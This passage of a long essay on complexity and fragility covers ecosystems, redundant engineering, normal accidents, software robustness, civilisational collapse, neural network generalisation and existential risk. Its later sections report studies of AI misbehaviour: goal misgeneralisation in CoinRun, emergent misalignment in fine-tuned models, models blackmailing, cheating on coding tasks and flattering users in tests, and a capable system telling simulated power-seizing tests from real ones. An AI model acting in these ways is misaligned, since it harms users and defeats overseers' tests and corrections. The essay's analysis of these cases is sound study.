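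Realistic connections can also make communities less stable. In Allesina and Tang's simulations with the same settings, predator–prey communities kept an even chance of stability up to 314 species when the links were random, but only up to 149 when the links followed a standard model of real food webs. Pointing out that nature isn't random is therefore not enough to answer May's argument.

May also assumed that each community had a balance at which every species had a positive population. Roberts objected in 1974 that many random communities have no such balance, so they could never have existed. He found that among communities of competing species that do have one, larger communities were more likely to be stable. *Robust coexistence in competitive ecological communities* (Lechón-Alonso, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in very large competitive communities such a balance is almost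 surely stable. This is because every population can be positive at the balance only if species limit their own growth more strongly than stability requires.

Their formula for the chance that such a balance exists is another version of *p*ⁿ, because all *n* populations must be positive. For 100 species whose effects on one another are uncorrelated, the chance is about 1.6 per cent if each species' effect on itself is 20 times the spread of its effects on others, and about 80 per cent if it is 30 times. Both ratios are more than enough for stability. Dougoud and colleagues (2018) also found that such balances disappear in random communities with many species unless interactions are weak, so a large random community is still unlikely to keep all its species. But in Lechón-Alonso and colleagues' model, some species die out and the rest settle into a stable balance.

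May's standard is also demanding because a community that doesn't return to one particular balance fails it, even if every species survives. Rohr, Bersier and Arditi (2025), in *Will a large complex model ecosystem be viable?*, confirmed that communities with many species almost always fail this test, then simulated what happened next. Some species died out, but the number of survivors rose steadily with the number at the start. Some populations would have grown forever without an artificial ceiling, so the simulations don't describe any real ecosystem. They do show that an unstable community isn't necessarily doomed. Similarly, a society that loses its currency and government and then settles into a different arrangement would fail May's test but still be viable in the paper's sense.

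Disturbance may help species coexist. *Spatiotemporal noise stabilizes unbounded diversity in strongly-competitive communities* (2026) describes a model in which random fluctuations across space and time let any number of strongly competing species persist. Ecologists still disagree about which of these mechanisms matters most in nature, but May's limit doesn't apply to all complex systems.

### Spare parts and shared causes

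Engineers choose how to connect parts, and they often add parts to make a system safer. By the *p*ⁿ formula, a machine that needs all of its 100 parts, each 99 per cent reliable, works only 37 per cent of the time. Suppose an engineer duplicates every part, so that the machine needs only one of each pair. If failures are independent, both parts of a pair fail only once in 10,000 times, and the machine, now with 200 parts, works 99 per cent of the time.

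In a *common-cause failure*, a single event disables several parts at once. A flood can disable both pumps, or the same technician can fit both valves backwards. The last column of the table assumes that one in ten failures of each part has a cause that disables every copy of that part.

| Copies of each part | Machine works if failures are independent | Machine works if one failure in ten is shared |
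|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 89.7% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 90.5% |

With two copies, shared causes make the machine fail about ten times as often as it would if the copies failed independently. A third copy hardly helps, because shared causes already account for most of the remaining failures.

Shared causes are also easy to miss. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim describes carmakers that had several suppliers of metallic paint. The carmakers discovered that all those suppliers depended on the same pigment factory only after the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut it down.

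Running several differently designed programs side by side gives less protection than multiplying their failure rates suggests, because their errors can be correlated. *Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2012) cites a study by Knight and Leveson that found correlated errors in programs written by separate teams for the same task.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. They are also *tightly coupled*, meaning there is little slack and one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Most single failures in such a system are harmless, but failures can combine in more ways than designers can foresee.

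Perrow's best-known example is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to believe it had closed. Thinking the reactor had too much water, they reduced the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Perrow warned that adding safety devices can make matters worse, because each one is another part that can fail, mislead an operator or interact with the others. The calculation for duplicated parts leaves out this risk because it assumes that a spare never causes trouble.

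Todd La Porte and other researchers replied by studying organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. These *high-reliability organisations* train their staff constantly, have them check one another's work, and encourage them to report small mistakes. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing if the deck isn't safe.

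This is good evidence that the way people run a system can offset much of the risk from its complexity. Perrow expected such accidents to be rare, so a few decades without one don't refute his theory, though this also makes the theory hard to test. A civilisation also can't practise for its own collapse, while the organisations in these studies have large budgets and crews that repeat the same operations thousands of times.

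### Preparing for the expected fire

Preparing a system very well for some shocks can leave it badly prepared for others. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, show this with a model forest on a square grid, where each cell holds a tree or is empty. When a spark hits a tree, the fire spreads to every tree connected to it. The aim is to have as many trees as possible left after the fire.

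If trees are planted at random, the yield falls once the forest is dense enough for most trees to connect, because one spark can then burn nearly everything. A designer can do much better by leaving lines of empty cells as firebreaks, with more of them where sparks are likely. On a 32-by-32 grid, a simple procedure that added trees one at a time, each in the best available place, left unburnt trees in more than 90 per cent of the cells on average. Such layouts are extremely rare among all possible layouts of the same density.

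They are also fragile in specific ways. A tree planted by mistake in a firebreak lets fire through, and sparks in unexpected places reach the large blocks the designer left undivided. Carlson and Doyle think the same pattern appears in power grids and computer networks, which cope with most ordinary faults but can suffer huge failures from small, unexpected ones.

In a smaller example, a forest has two regions of 1,000 trees each, and a fire burns the whole compartment it starts in. The owner can afford 11 compartments in total and divides each region into compartments of equal size. The table gives the average number of trees lost per fire.

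| Compartments | 99% of fires start in the west | Half start in each region |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in the west, 1 in the east | 109 | 550 |
| 6 in the west, 5 in the east | 167 | 183 |

If the owner is right about where fires start, the first layout is the best possible, and the second loses 58 more trees per fire. But the first is three times worse than the second if fires start equally often in both regions. Both forests have the same number of compartments, so the fragility comes from fitting the design too closely to one forecast.

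Carlson and Doyle accept that designers can protect against flaws and surprises by giving up some yield. In a reply to their work, *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (2002), Newman, Girvan and colleagues consider designers for whom a loss twice as large is more than twice as bad. The designs that suit these designers avoid total ruin and are more robust, so whether optimisation produces extreme fragility depends on what people optimise for.

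### Random changes to working software

Software seems like the clearest case of brittle design, because one wrong character can stop a program from running. Schulte and colleagues tested this with 22 programs, from short sorting routines to widely used tools. They copied, deleted or swapped randomly chosen pieces of code, then ran each altered program through its tests. They changed only code that the tests ran, since changes to any other code would have passed automatically.

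On average, 36.8 per cent of the altered programs still passed every test, and no program scored below 21.2 per cent. By this measure, software is more fragile than the resistance enzyme described earlier, which survives about two-thirds of small changes, but much less fragile than a combination lock.

These figures depend on how thorough the tests were. When the test for one sorting program required only that it run without crashing, 84.8 per cent of the altered versions passed. Ordinary tests can also miss security holes, slower running and wrong answers to unusual inputs. The team therefore looked at four sorting programs whose tests exercised every instruction, and about 27 per cent of changes still passed. They also checked 35 passing versions of one program by hand. All of them sorted correctly, and many differed only in the spacing of their output or in steps that didn't affect the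 result.

Longer programs were no more brittle in this experiment. A program with 9,126 lines and more than 13,000 tests survived 32 to 38 per cent of changes, depending on whether the team altered its source code or the compiled instructions. The sorting programs, each under 40 lines, survived 21 to 30 per cent. This is only one comparison, but it is evidence against the idea that a larger design must be more sensitive to each small change.

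If each change to a program has an independent 37 per cent chance of being harmless, the program has less than a 1 per cent chance of still working after five changes. But when Schulte and colleagues tested a sorting program after every change and kept only the versions that passed, they reached working versions 250 changes away from the original.

They also suggested running many altered versions side by side, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. To test this, they planted 15 bugs in one program and picked ten altered versions that each happened to fix one of them. On average, the ten together fixed only 1.7 different bugs, which is better than ten identical copies would do but much worse than ten independent designs would.

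### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim applies the case against complexity to civilisation. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, according to which some technology may, by default, destroy any civilisation that discovers it. Manheim adds that a civilisation might also collapse from the accumulation of harmless inventions. His *fragile world hypothesis* is that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough for complete collapse is almost certain. Over unlimited time, even a small constant risk would make collapse almost certain, so the distinctive claim is that fragility keeps rising.

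Manheim's main example is farming. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draught animals, and could often borrow from a neighbour if something went wrong. A modern farm may depend on satellite positioning, computer chips and remote servers that help schedule watering. Manheim models this dependence with the *p*ⁿ formula. But more components don't have to mean more failures. Twenty components that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year give an 18 per cent chance that at least one fails, and so do 200 components with a 0.1 per cent chance each. Manheim shows that farms have more dependencies, but he doesn't measure whether these are becoming more reliable.

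Connections can also reduce risk. A region that trades with others can import grain when its harvest fails. As in May's communities, the effect of an extra link depends on whether it spreads damage or helps absorb it.

Manheim has better arguments than the formula. A company can lose no more than everything it has, even if its failure ruins many others, so it will spend less on resilience than society needs. Companies also prevent many small failures, which would have revealed weaknesses. People may then keep building on an unsafe system until it fails in a much bigger way. Manheim called this problem a "complexity overhang" in an earlier draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018).

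A failure can become a collapse only if people are also unable to go back to simpler technology, perhaps because they have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who understood it have left, and if failures spread from system to system or share a cause. Manheim accepts that several large failures at once would be extremely unlikely if they were independent, so his hypothesis depends heavily on common causes. Some evidence for these comes from research he cites on firms in consumer goods, health care and manufacturing, which found that 12 to 13 per cent of their direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further back in the chain. That overlap is enough to undermine simple calculations that treat spare suppliers as independent, but it is far from a single point of failure for the whole economy.

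He also contrasts technology with ecosystems. Many different species in an ecosystem can do the same job, while engineers usually provide a backup nearly identical to the original and plan for the faults they expect. Carlson and Doyle's forest supports this part of his case, because a design that performs very well in expected conditions can do very badly in others. But their forest can also be made safer with a modest loss of performance, and Manheim says modern computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be. So certain incentives, rather than complexity itself, are likely to make systems more fragile.

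Manheim makes the hypothesis conditional in much the same way. He says it would be false if new technology favoured robustness in every critical system, if resources became so abundant that spare capacity was cheap, or if people became good at finding hidden weaknesses. Nobody has ruled out all three, so "almost certain" is too strong. A more reasonable conclusion is that a civilisation which keeps cutting its reserves and sharing its suppliers will have fewer small failures but a higher risk of a very large one.

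Even a complete collapse might not mean extinction. In the 2018 draft, Manheim thought it implausible that a near-total loss of food supplies would leave no self-sufficient group large enough to rebuild. He worried that shortages would develop gradually and that desperate people would take huge risks to seize the remaining supplies, so the groups best able to survive would come under attack. How likely that is depends on how people behave in a famine, which can't be worked out from the number of parts in the failed system.

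## Whether evolution and training favour designs that work

Evolution and the training of neural networks both search enormous design spaces unevenly. Selection keeps the designs that do best by some standard, but only from among those that turn up, and some kinds turn up far more often than others. This unevenness, or *generation bias*, can make a search more or less likely to reach working designs.

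### Forms that mutation produces most often

Many strings of RNA letters can fold into the same shape, but far more strings fold into some shapes than into others. According to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, the most common shape for strings of 20 letters is 10 orders of magnitude more frequent than the rarest. For strings of 100 letters, the estimated difference is more than 50 orders of magnitude.

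Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, simulated how evolution is affected when mutation produces some shapes more often than others. The time a population took to discover a shape was roughly inversely proportional to how often mutation produced it. They then gave a population two fitter shapes to find, one of which mutation produced more often. The more frequent shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rarer one was much fitter, because it usually spread first.

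A new mutation with a small advantage spreads through a large population with a probability of roughly twice that advantage, and otherwise dies out by chance. Suppose a common form has an advantage of 1 per cent and a rare form has one of 10 per cent. Each time they arise, the common form has a 2 per cent chance of spreading and the rare form a 20 per cent chance. If the common form arises 1,000 times as often, it has a 99 per cent chance of spreading first. In Schaper and Louis's simulation, no single mutation led from one of the two better shapes to the other, so a population that had settled on the worse of the two couldn't easily move to the better one.

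Johnston, Dingle, Louis and colleagues (2022) later argued in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* that the common forms are the simple ones. They explain this with a variation on the typing monkey. A monkey hitting 50 keys at random has about a 1 in 10¹⁶⁹⁹ chance of typing 0101 and so on for 1,000 digits. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, the monkey can produce the same digits by typing "print '01' 500 times;". That takes 21 characters, so the chance is about 1 in 10³⁶. Genes also work more like instructions than like a drawing of the finished body, so forms that need only short instructions should arise much more often than forms that need long ones.

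Simulations of evolution have used square tiles that stick together as a simple model of how proteins assemble into larger complexes. There are 13,079,255 possible shapes made of 16 tiles, and only 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn. When the simulations selected for shapes with 16 tiles but made all such shapes equally fit, those 17 made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that evolved, so selection can't explain why so many were symmetrical.

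Real molecules show a similar pattern. About 3 million shapes are possible for RNA strings of 30 letters, but a database of natural RNA contains only 17,603 of them. The shapes that random strings fold into most often also tend to be the most common in the database. A shape missing from nature may therefore work well but have hardly ever arisen, which is another reason not to treat the empty parts of a design space as failures.

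Other studies suggest that generation bias is widespread. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* (2026) finds it in all three molecular models tested, and *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* describes it in the nine-gene figures that Dawkins drew by computer. But Johnston and colleagues warn that the bias may be weak for traits that depend on many genes, which mutation can push in any direction.

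The bias can make evolved designs less fragile. When many strings fold into the same shape, each tends to have more neighbours that also fold into it, so common shapes usually survive mutation better. But the bias can also keep the best designs from ever appearing.

### Why trained networks generalise

The parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* relies on the fact that trained neural networks usually do well on examples they haven't seen. That fact is harder to explain. Networks are trained by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small changes to each parameter to reduce the network's errors on the training examples, and parameter settings that overfit would do just as well on those examples.

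Some of these bad settings are very close to the good ones. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to separate two groups of points. They paused at intervals during training and searched nearby for settings that fitted the training examples but failed on new ones. To find them, they rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. They found such settings every time they checked. The bad networks classified less than 53 per cent of new examples correctly, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while ordinary training ended with a network that classified 98.5 per cent correctly.

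Huang and colleagues think ordinary training misses the bad settings because they take up so little room. Each good setting is surrounded by a wide basin of similar settings that also fit the training examples, while the basins around bad settings are narrower. The volume of a basin grows with the *n*th power of its width, where *n* is the number of parameters. In a network with 270,000 parameters, a basin that is 10 per cent narrower in every direction therefore has a volume more than 12,000 orders of magnitude smaller. When they measured basins for a network that reads house numbers, the good ones were larger by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude.

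This counting argument favours success. It counts parameter settings, whereas the parody counted functions, and by this count good networks outnumber bad ones. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the count is enough to explain generalisation or whether gradient descent also steers towards good networks.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues compared how often gradient descent arrives at a particular function with how often random parameters that fit the training examples compute it. They reported that the two probabilities were closely correlated, and concluded that gradient descent isn't the main source of the bias towards simple functions. In 2022 Chiang and colleagues did without gradient descent, drawing parameters at random until a network got every training example right. They argued that such networks generalise because the good settings fill most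 of the space.

This method, called guess and check, only works for tiny problems, because a random function has about a 1 in 4 billion (1 in 2³²) chance of giving the right yes-or-no answer to all 32 examples. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with up to 32 examples in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), and their random networks did worse than trained networks on new examples. They attributed Chiang and colleagues' earlier result to how that team set up its networks.

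Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of data explains much of the disagreement. They studied networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 parameters, each either +1 or −1. Guessing networks at random until one fit the data would have taken far too long, so they used a method from physics that estimates how many networks have each score by moving through the space and avoiding scores it has already visited often. As the number of training images rose from 30 to 300 to 600, the advantage of gradient descent over a random network that fits the data generally shrank. So the optimiser seems to matter most when there is little data, and the shape of the space matters more as data accumulates. But these networks were very small, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one of another group's examples, the advantage of the good settings disappeared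 once the network was wide enough.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) finds that training isn't equally likely to end at every point within a basin, so volume can't fully explain where training ends up. The paper still treats it as reasonable that volume determines which basin training reaches.

Madhow and Wang (2026) have now also proved, in *Deep lifts*, that random networks can generalise. They assume that a small network, with *d* layers of *w* units each, explains the data. It can be built into a much larger network, with *D* layers of *W* units each, in a huge number of ways, because many of the spare parameters can vary without changing the answers. This resembles Hubinger's point about programs with unused memory. They prove that a large network picked at random from those that fit *n* examples is very likely to have an error rate on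 new cases of at most about *wdWD*/*n*, ignoring constants and logarithms. Doubling the number of examples roughly halves that limit. A similar result holds even if someone has falsified some of the training answers.

The proof requires a small network that explains the data. The same bias leads to mistakes when the right answer isn't the one with the widest basin. Huang and colleagues showed this with red and blue points in nested rings. Networks found the circle that separated the inner rings when the gap between them was wide. When the gap was very narrow, they instead drew odd boundaries around individual points, because a circle would have had to pass very close to many of the points.

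### Useful changes near a trained model

Picking parameters at random has an astronomically small chance of producing a working large language model. But once a model has been trained on a large amount of text, many models with slightly different parameters may also be useful. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made small random changes to every parameter of trained models with between half a billion and 32 billion parameters, then tested the results on mathematical problems. The larger the model, the larger the share of random changes that improved its score. In untrained networks, random changes achieved almost nothing.

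*Modular Norm RandOpt* (2026) measured these shares for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on two tests. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Rise in score after a random change | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 percentage point | 30.9% | 22.2% |
| At least 2 points | 16.0% | 9.6% |
| At least 3 points | 6.7% | 3.1% |
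| At least 5 points | 0.43% | 0.13% |

Some of the small gains are probably luck. The Countdown test had 500 questions, so one point is five questions. Suppose a change affects the model's answers to 40 questions, and each is equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The score would rise by at least one point 21 per cent of the time, even though the model was no better at Countdown. It would almost never rise by five points. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) checked for luck by trying 300 random changes on each of 18 models, keeping the best 20 for each, and retesting those on new GSM8K questions. In six of the models none of the 20 still helped, and on average only about a fifth did.

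Gan and Isola also combined variants of a model. They generated up to 5,000 by changing the model at random, kept the 50 that scored highest, and chose each answer by a vote among them. This mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training, although voting improved those methods too. On GSM8K, the score of a model with 3 billion parameters rose to 86.7 per cent. Of the increase, 19 points came from putting answers it already had into the required format, and 12.3 points came from solving problems it had previously got wrong.

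In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced these gains but doubt the explanation. They left the model's parameters unchanged and only added a fixed random preference for some words over others when the model chose its output. On a set of harder mathematics problems, this raised one model's score from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent for changing all the parameters. They conclude that most of the gain comes from producing varied answers, keeping the variants that score well, and voting. They don't rule out that good variants are common near trained models, but high scores from voting are no longer strong evidence for it.

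The individual scores in the table still suggest that small random changes needn't ruin a trained model. Judged by how well it solves Countdown puzzles, such a model is a very rare but fairly sturdy design, like the enzymes with many working neighbours. How good a variant looks also depends on the task used to judge it, since Gan and Isola found that the variants that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others.

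### When the rule that generalises is the wrong one

Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want", since otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. This is true in the situations where people have tried these systems and kept using them. But Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a network generalises well depends on the inputs it receives after training as well as on its training data.

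The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

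The AI ran through those levels well despite never having seen them, so this wasn't overfitting. Its behaviour fitted the rule "go to the right-hand end", which had earned the same reward as "get the coin" on every training level. Adding more such levels could not have separated the two rules, so something other than the reward had to determine which one the AI's behaviour would fit. A bias towards simple rules would probably favour going right, since that doesn't require recognising a coin.

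The researchers also placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, and the AI then ignored it much less often. If 2 per cent of 100,000 levels have a moved coin, the wrong rule loses reward in 2,000 levels. Adding a few levels of this kind can therefore reduce an error that a huge number of ordinary levels would leave in place, provided that someone has thought of the difference in advance.

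Language models can also learn something much broader than their trainers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. On a set of unrelated questions, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time. The original model almost never did. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared, although the code was the same. The model trained on the original examples had apparently learned something like a willingness to harm the user, which spread to other subjects.

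In a follow-up, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues asked why the models didn't learn to misbehave on just one subject. They could train a model to give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise, but only by adding a penalty for changes in its answers on other subjects. The generally harmful version fitted the training examples with smaller changes to the parameters, and random changes disturbed it less. Simplicity and stability, which help to explain why networks learn addition, therefore favoured the worse model here.

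But good behaviour can spread in the same way. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred examples of harmless behaviour were enough to undo most of the effect. Both results suggest that training tends towards whatever broad character most simply explains the examples, so a developer needs to know what character the examples imply. Neither result shows that training tends towards good or bad goals in general.

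Developers may catch some faults of this kind before release. Suppose a company decides not to release a new model because tests show that it doesn't reliably stay within the limits its developers set. The model might have the wrong goal, or it might have the right goal but give too little weight to limits, and the test result alone wouldn't show which. Such a case would count against the idea that economic pressure is enough to make training produce what people want, since the company had every commercial reason to want a model it could release. The developers would also be adding a further stage of selection, but it could remove only designs whose faults appear in tests.

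### What human evolution shows about AI goals

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect powerful AI systems to have goals that nobody intended, and use human evolution as their main analogy. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it didn't produce people whose main aim is to have as many as possible. It gave them tastes for things like sugar, fat and sex, which led to descendants in the conditions of the time. People later invented ice cream and contraception, which let them satisfy these tastes without leaving more descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted ice cream from the rule "leave more descendants", and that it will be just as hard to predict what an AI will pursue once it has new options.

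The argument has the same structure as the coin game. For most of human history, a taste for sugar and the goal of leaving descendants would have led to much the same behaviour, so selection could hardly favour one over the other. Whether the result was a failure depends on the standard. Humans have been very successful at reproducing so far, with about 8 billion people now alive. But in many rich countries people have too few children to replace themselves, and they don't see this as a mistake to correct for the sake of their genes.

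Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the analogy between evolution and training. They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company whose work could destroy the world, according to its critics. They point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, while an adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They compare evolution to designing a learning procedure and leaving it to run, and say they are not surprised that the results were hard to foresee.

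They think that training an AI is more like bringing up a child than like evolution. Someone who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too. This is a fair reason to expect training to shape an AI's goals more closely than evolution shaped ours. But evolution has prepared a child's brain to learn from other people, and a network starts without that preparation. Even in people, the link between upbringing and goals is imperfect. The medieval Church condemned interest, but merchants devised contracts that paid it under other names.

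The difference in precision also matters less than it seems. Gradient descent could adjust every parameter of the AI that played CoinRun, but the AI still learned to run to the end of the level rather than to get the coin. Fine control over a network helps only when the training signal distinguishes the goal people want from the alternatives. When it does, Barnett and colleagues are right that training has a large advantage over natural selection.

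Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which existing models blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users or made antisemitic remarks, and take them as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all familiar human vices, and that they are rare. They seem right about the behaviour, and their view fits the results on insecure code, where models began to resemble a human villain. But an AI with human vices could still be dangerous. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay noted that human preferences overlap only in part, so a single person who became superintelligent might also cause a disaster.

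Yudkowsky and Soares think that friendly behaviour proves little, since developers train models to sound friendly and many different goals could make a system act that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office might also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people have long experience of what colleagues do when they could cause harm, and there is no such record for AI systems with the power to take control.

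Developers can vary where the coin appears in a game's training levels, but they can't safely test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to seize power. They have to simulate the opportunity, and a capable system may be able to tell that it isn't real.

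## Whether failures can be corrected before they are final

Developers who give an AI a simulated opportunity to seize power are trying to find flaws in it while they can still correct them. Evolution and engineering also depend on correction, and they find working designs among enormous numbers of possibilities largely because most failures leave something to start again from. A company that loses a rocket, for instance, can usually build another. But humanity has only one history, so people can learn from a disaster only if some survive.

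### Many trials and one history

The American company SpaceX lost its first three rockets. The first Falcon 1 caught fire soon after lift-off in 2006, and the second spun out of control in 2007 before reaching orbit. On the third flight, in August 2008, leftover thrust pushed the first stage into the second just after they separated. The engineers lengthened the delay before separation, and eight weeks later the fourth rocket reached orbit. The company's next rocket, Falcon 9, had flown more than 400 times by the end of 2024, with two complete failures in flight and one explosion on the launch pad, a failure rate below 1 per cent.

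No single try needs a high chance of success when a failure can be followed by another try. If each of SpaceX's early launches had an independent one-in-three chance, four launches would have an 80 per cent chance of producing at least one success. But SpaceX had a limited number of tries, and its founder, Elon Musk, has said that a fourth failure would have finished the company. Bankruptcy would have been an absorbing state for SpaceX, but not for rocketry, because other companies would have gone on building rockets.

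A far larger share of evolution's trials fail. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall note in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) that over 99 per cent of all species that have ever existed are extinct. In *Q&A* (2012), the ecologist Robert May put the average lifespan of an animal species in the fossil record at around 1 to 10 million years, citing estimates of about 1 million years for mammals and 11 million for invertebrates. Some of these extinctions are only changes of name, where one species gradually turned into the next, as happened in the horse's ancestry. Even so, most lineages ended, and life continued because the survivors diversified.

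Mass extinctions may even help evolution in the long run. *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution* describes a simulation in which each organism occupies a square on a grid, which stands for a way of life, and has its own chance of producing offspring that move to a neighbouring square. In the simulation, mass extinctions could favour lineages that change more readily. But the benefit goes to whatever lives afterwards. Life as a whole can flourish despite a failure rate of 99 per cent, but humanity is in the position of a single species.

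Humanity would, however, survive many disasters. To cause extinction, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat or fail to respond to it in time. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse, because people could recover from the first, though it would take centuries.

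### Weak warnings and the cost of safety

*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* doubts that people will correct the failures that matter most. In its thought experiment, Cthulhu, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, is asleep in the Pacific and will wake in about 200 years and destroy humanity. Everyone accepts the evidence, and nations could prevent this together at a large but affordable cost. The paper still expects them to fail, because they would have to pay now for a much later benefit, and anyone who paid would fall behind those who didn't.

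The author thinks a useful warning has to come early enough for people to act and be painful enough to make them commit resources. It also has to track the real danger instead of a substitute that people can manipulate. Donald Hobson, who commented on the essay, points out that everyone would die if people stopped eating, yet nobody lists this as an existential risk, because hunger warns them in time. The author accepts the example but replies that a few threats without such warnings would be enough to cause extinction.

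The argument about competition depends on whether spending on safety slows growth. Suppose two equally rich countries could each grow by 3 per cent a year, but one spends money on safety and grows by only 2.5 per cent. After 100 years it has 38 per cent of their combined income, and after 200 years 27 per cent. Now suppose it spends half a per cent of its income on safety each year, but takes the money from consumption rather than investment. It then grows as fast as its rival and keeps half of their combined income indefinitely. The argument is strong if safety spending slows growth and weak if it only reduces consumption, and the essay doesn't establish which is more common.

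The author argues that foresight doesn't remove the disadvantage. Someone who correctly predicts a great change ten years ahead and spends money preparing for it has less money for competing with rivals in the meantime. By the time the change comes, people who ignored the prediction may have enough power to decide what happens. Hobson objects that the author assumes nearly perfect competition, in which nobody plans, while assuming that everyone can destroy the world. Hobson argues that rivals in such a world would routinely attack one another with terrible weapons, so they would all have shelters and defences. Hobson thinks a weapon that can only destroy everyone, and can't be aimed at an enemy, is a rather special case. The author thinks technology will give more and more people such weapons.

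The author considers the strongest objection to be that almost any goal requires staying alive, so sufficiently intelligent people, institutions or AI systems should protect the civilisation they depend on, whatever else they want. The author concedes that the hypothesis is wrong if this works in practice, but expects the need for such protection to be understood too late, or by people who lose power when they act on it.

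### Learning from disasters that people survive

Competition can also reward caution. The author compares this to the immune system, which evolved because infections were common and usually survivable, so animals with better defences left more descendants. But the author thinks existential threats are too rare and too severe to select for defences this way. Several readers reply that lesser disasters are common. They say groups that prepare for pandemics suffer fewer of them, and tribes whose members pursue only their own short-term gain tend to disappear.

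One reader doubts that selection among societies can achieve much, because there have been too few of them. Another answers that societies don't have to die for lessons to spread, since people can learn from what happened to their neighbours and copy the customs of those who survived. This seems right, and it is a major difference from the bacteria in the earlier experiments, which could inherit successful changes but had no way to learn from the failures of others. Learning from neighbours helps only with threats that have already harmed someone, though, and the author warns that experience of old threats may not prepare people for new ones.

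The author, who is Ukrainian, gives an example that partly supports the critics. People who wanted Ukraine to prepare for a Russian invasion had mostly lost out to people who opposed preparing, and the author thinks a more competent invader would have succeeded. But the first attack failed, and the war then lasted long enough for Ukrainians to reorganise their society around survival. They could correct the mistake because the disaster was slow and incomplete.

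Technology may make such lessons rarer. A reader points out that a tribe quickly notices when one of its members acts selfishly, while it may be very hard to find out who released a pathogen. He thinks the best hope with AI is a serious but survivable accident early enough to frighten people into preparing, and that slowing development would leave more time for this. Suppose survivable accidents are ten times as common as fatal ones and the two kinds occur in random order. The chance that a survivable one comes first is then 91 per cent. If people need three survivable accidents before they act, the chance that all three come before a fatal one is 75 per cent. If the two kinds are equally common, these chances are 50 and 12.5 per cent. Tests can provide the same lesson without an accident if they reveal a fault and lead the company to withhold the model.

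Hobson's best evidence that people can act together in time is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Governments agreed the treaty two years later, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. Countries have stopped producing and using about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty controls. UN scientists expect the layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

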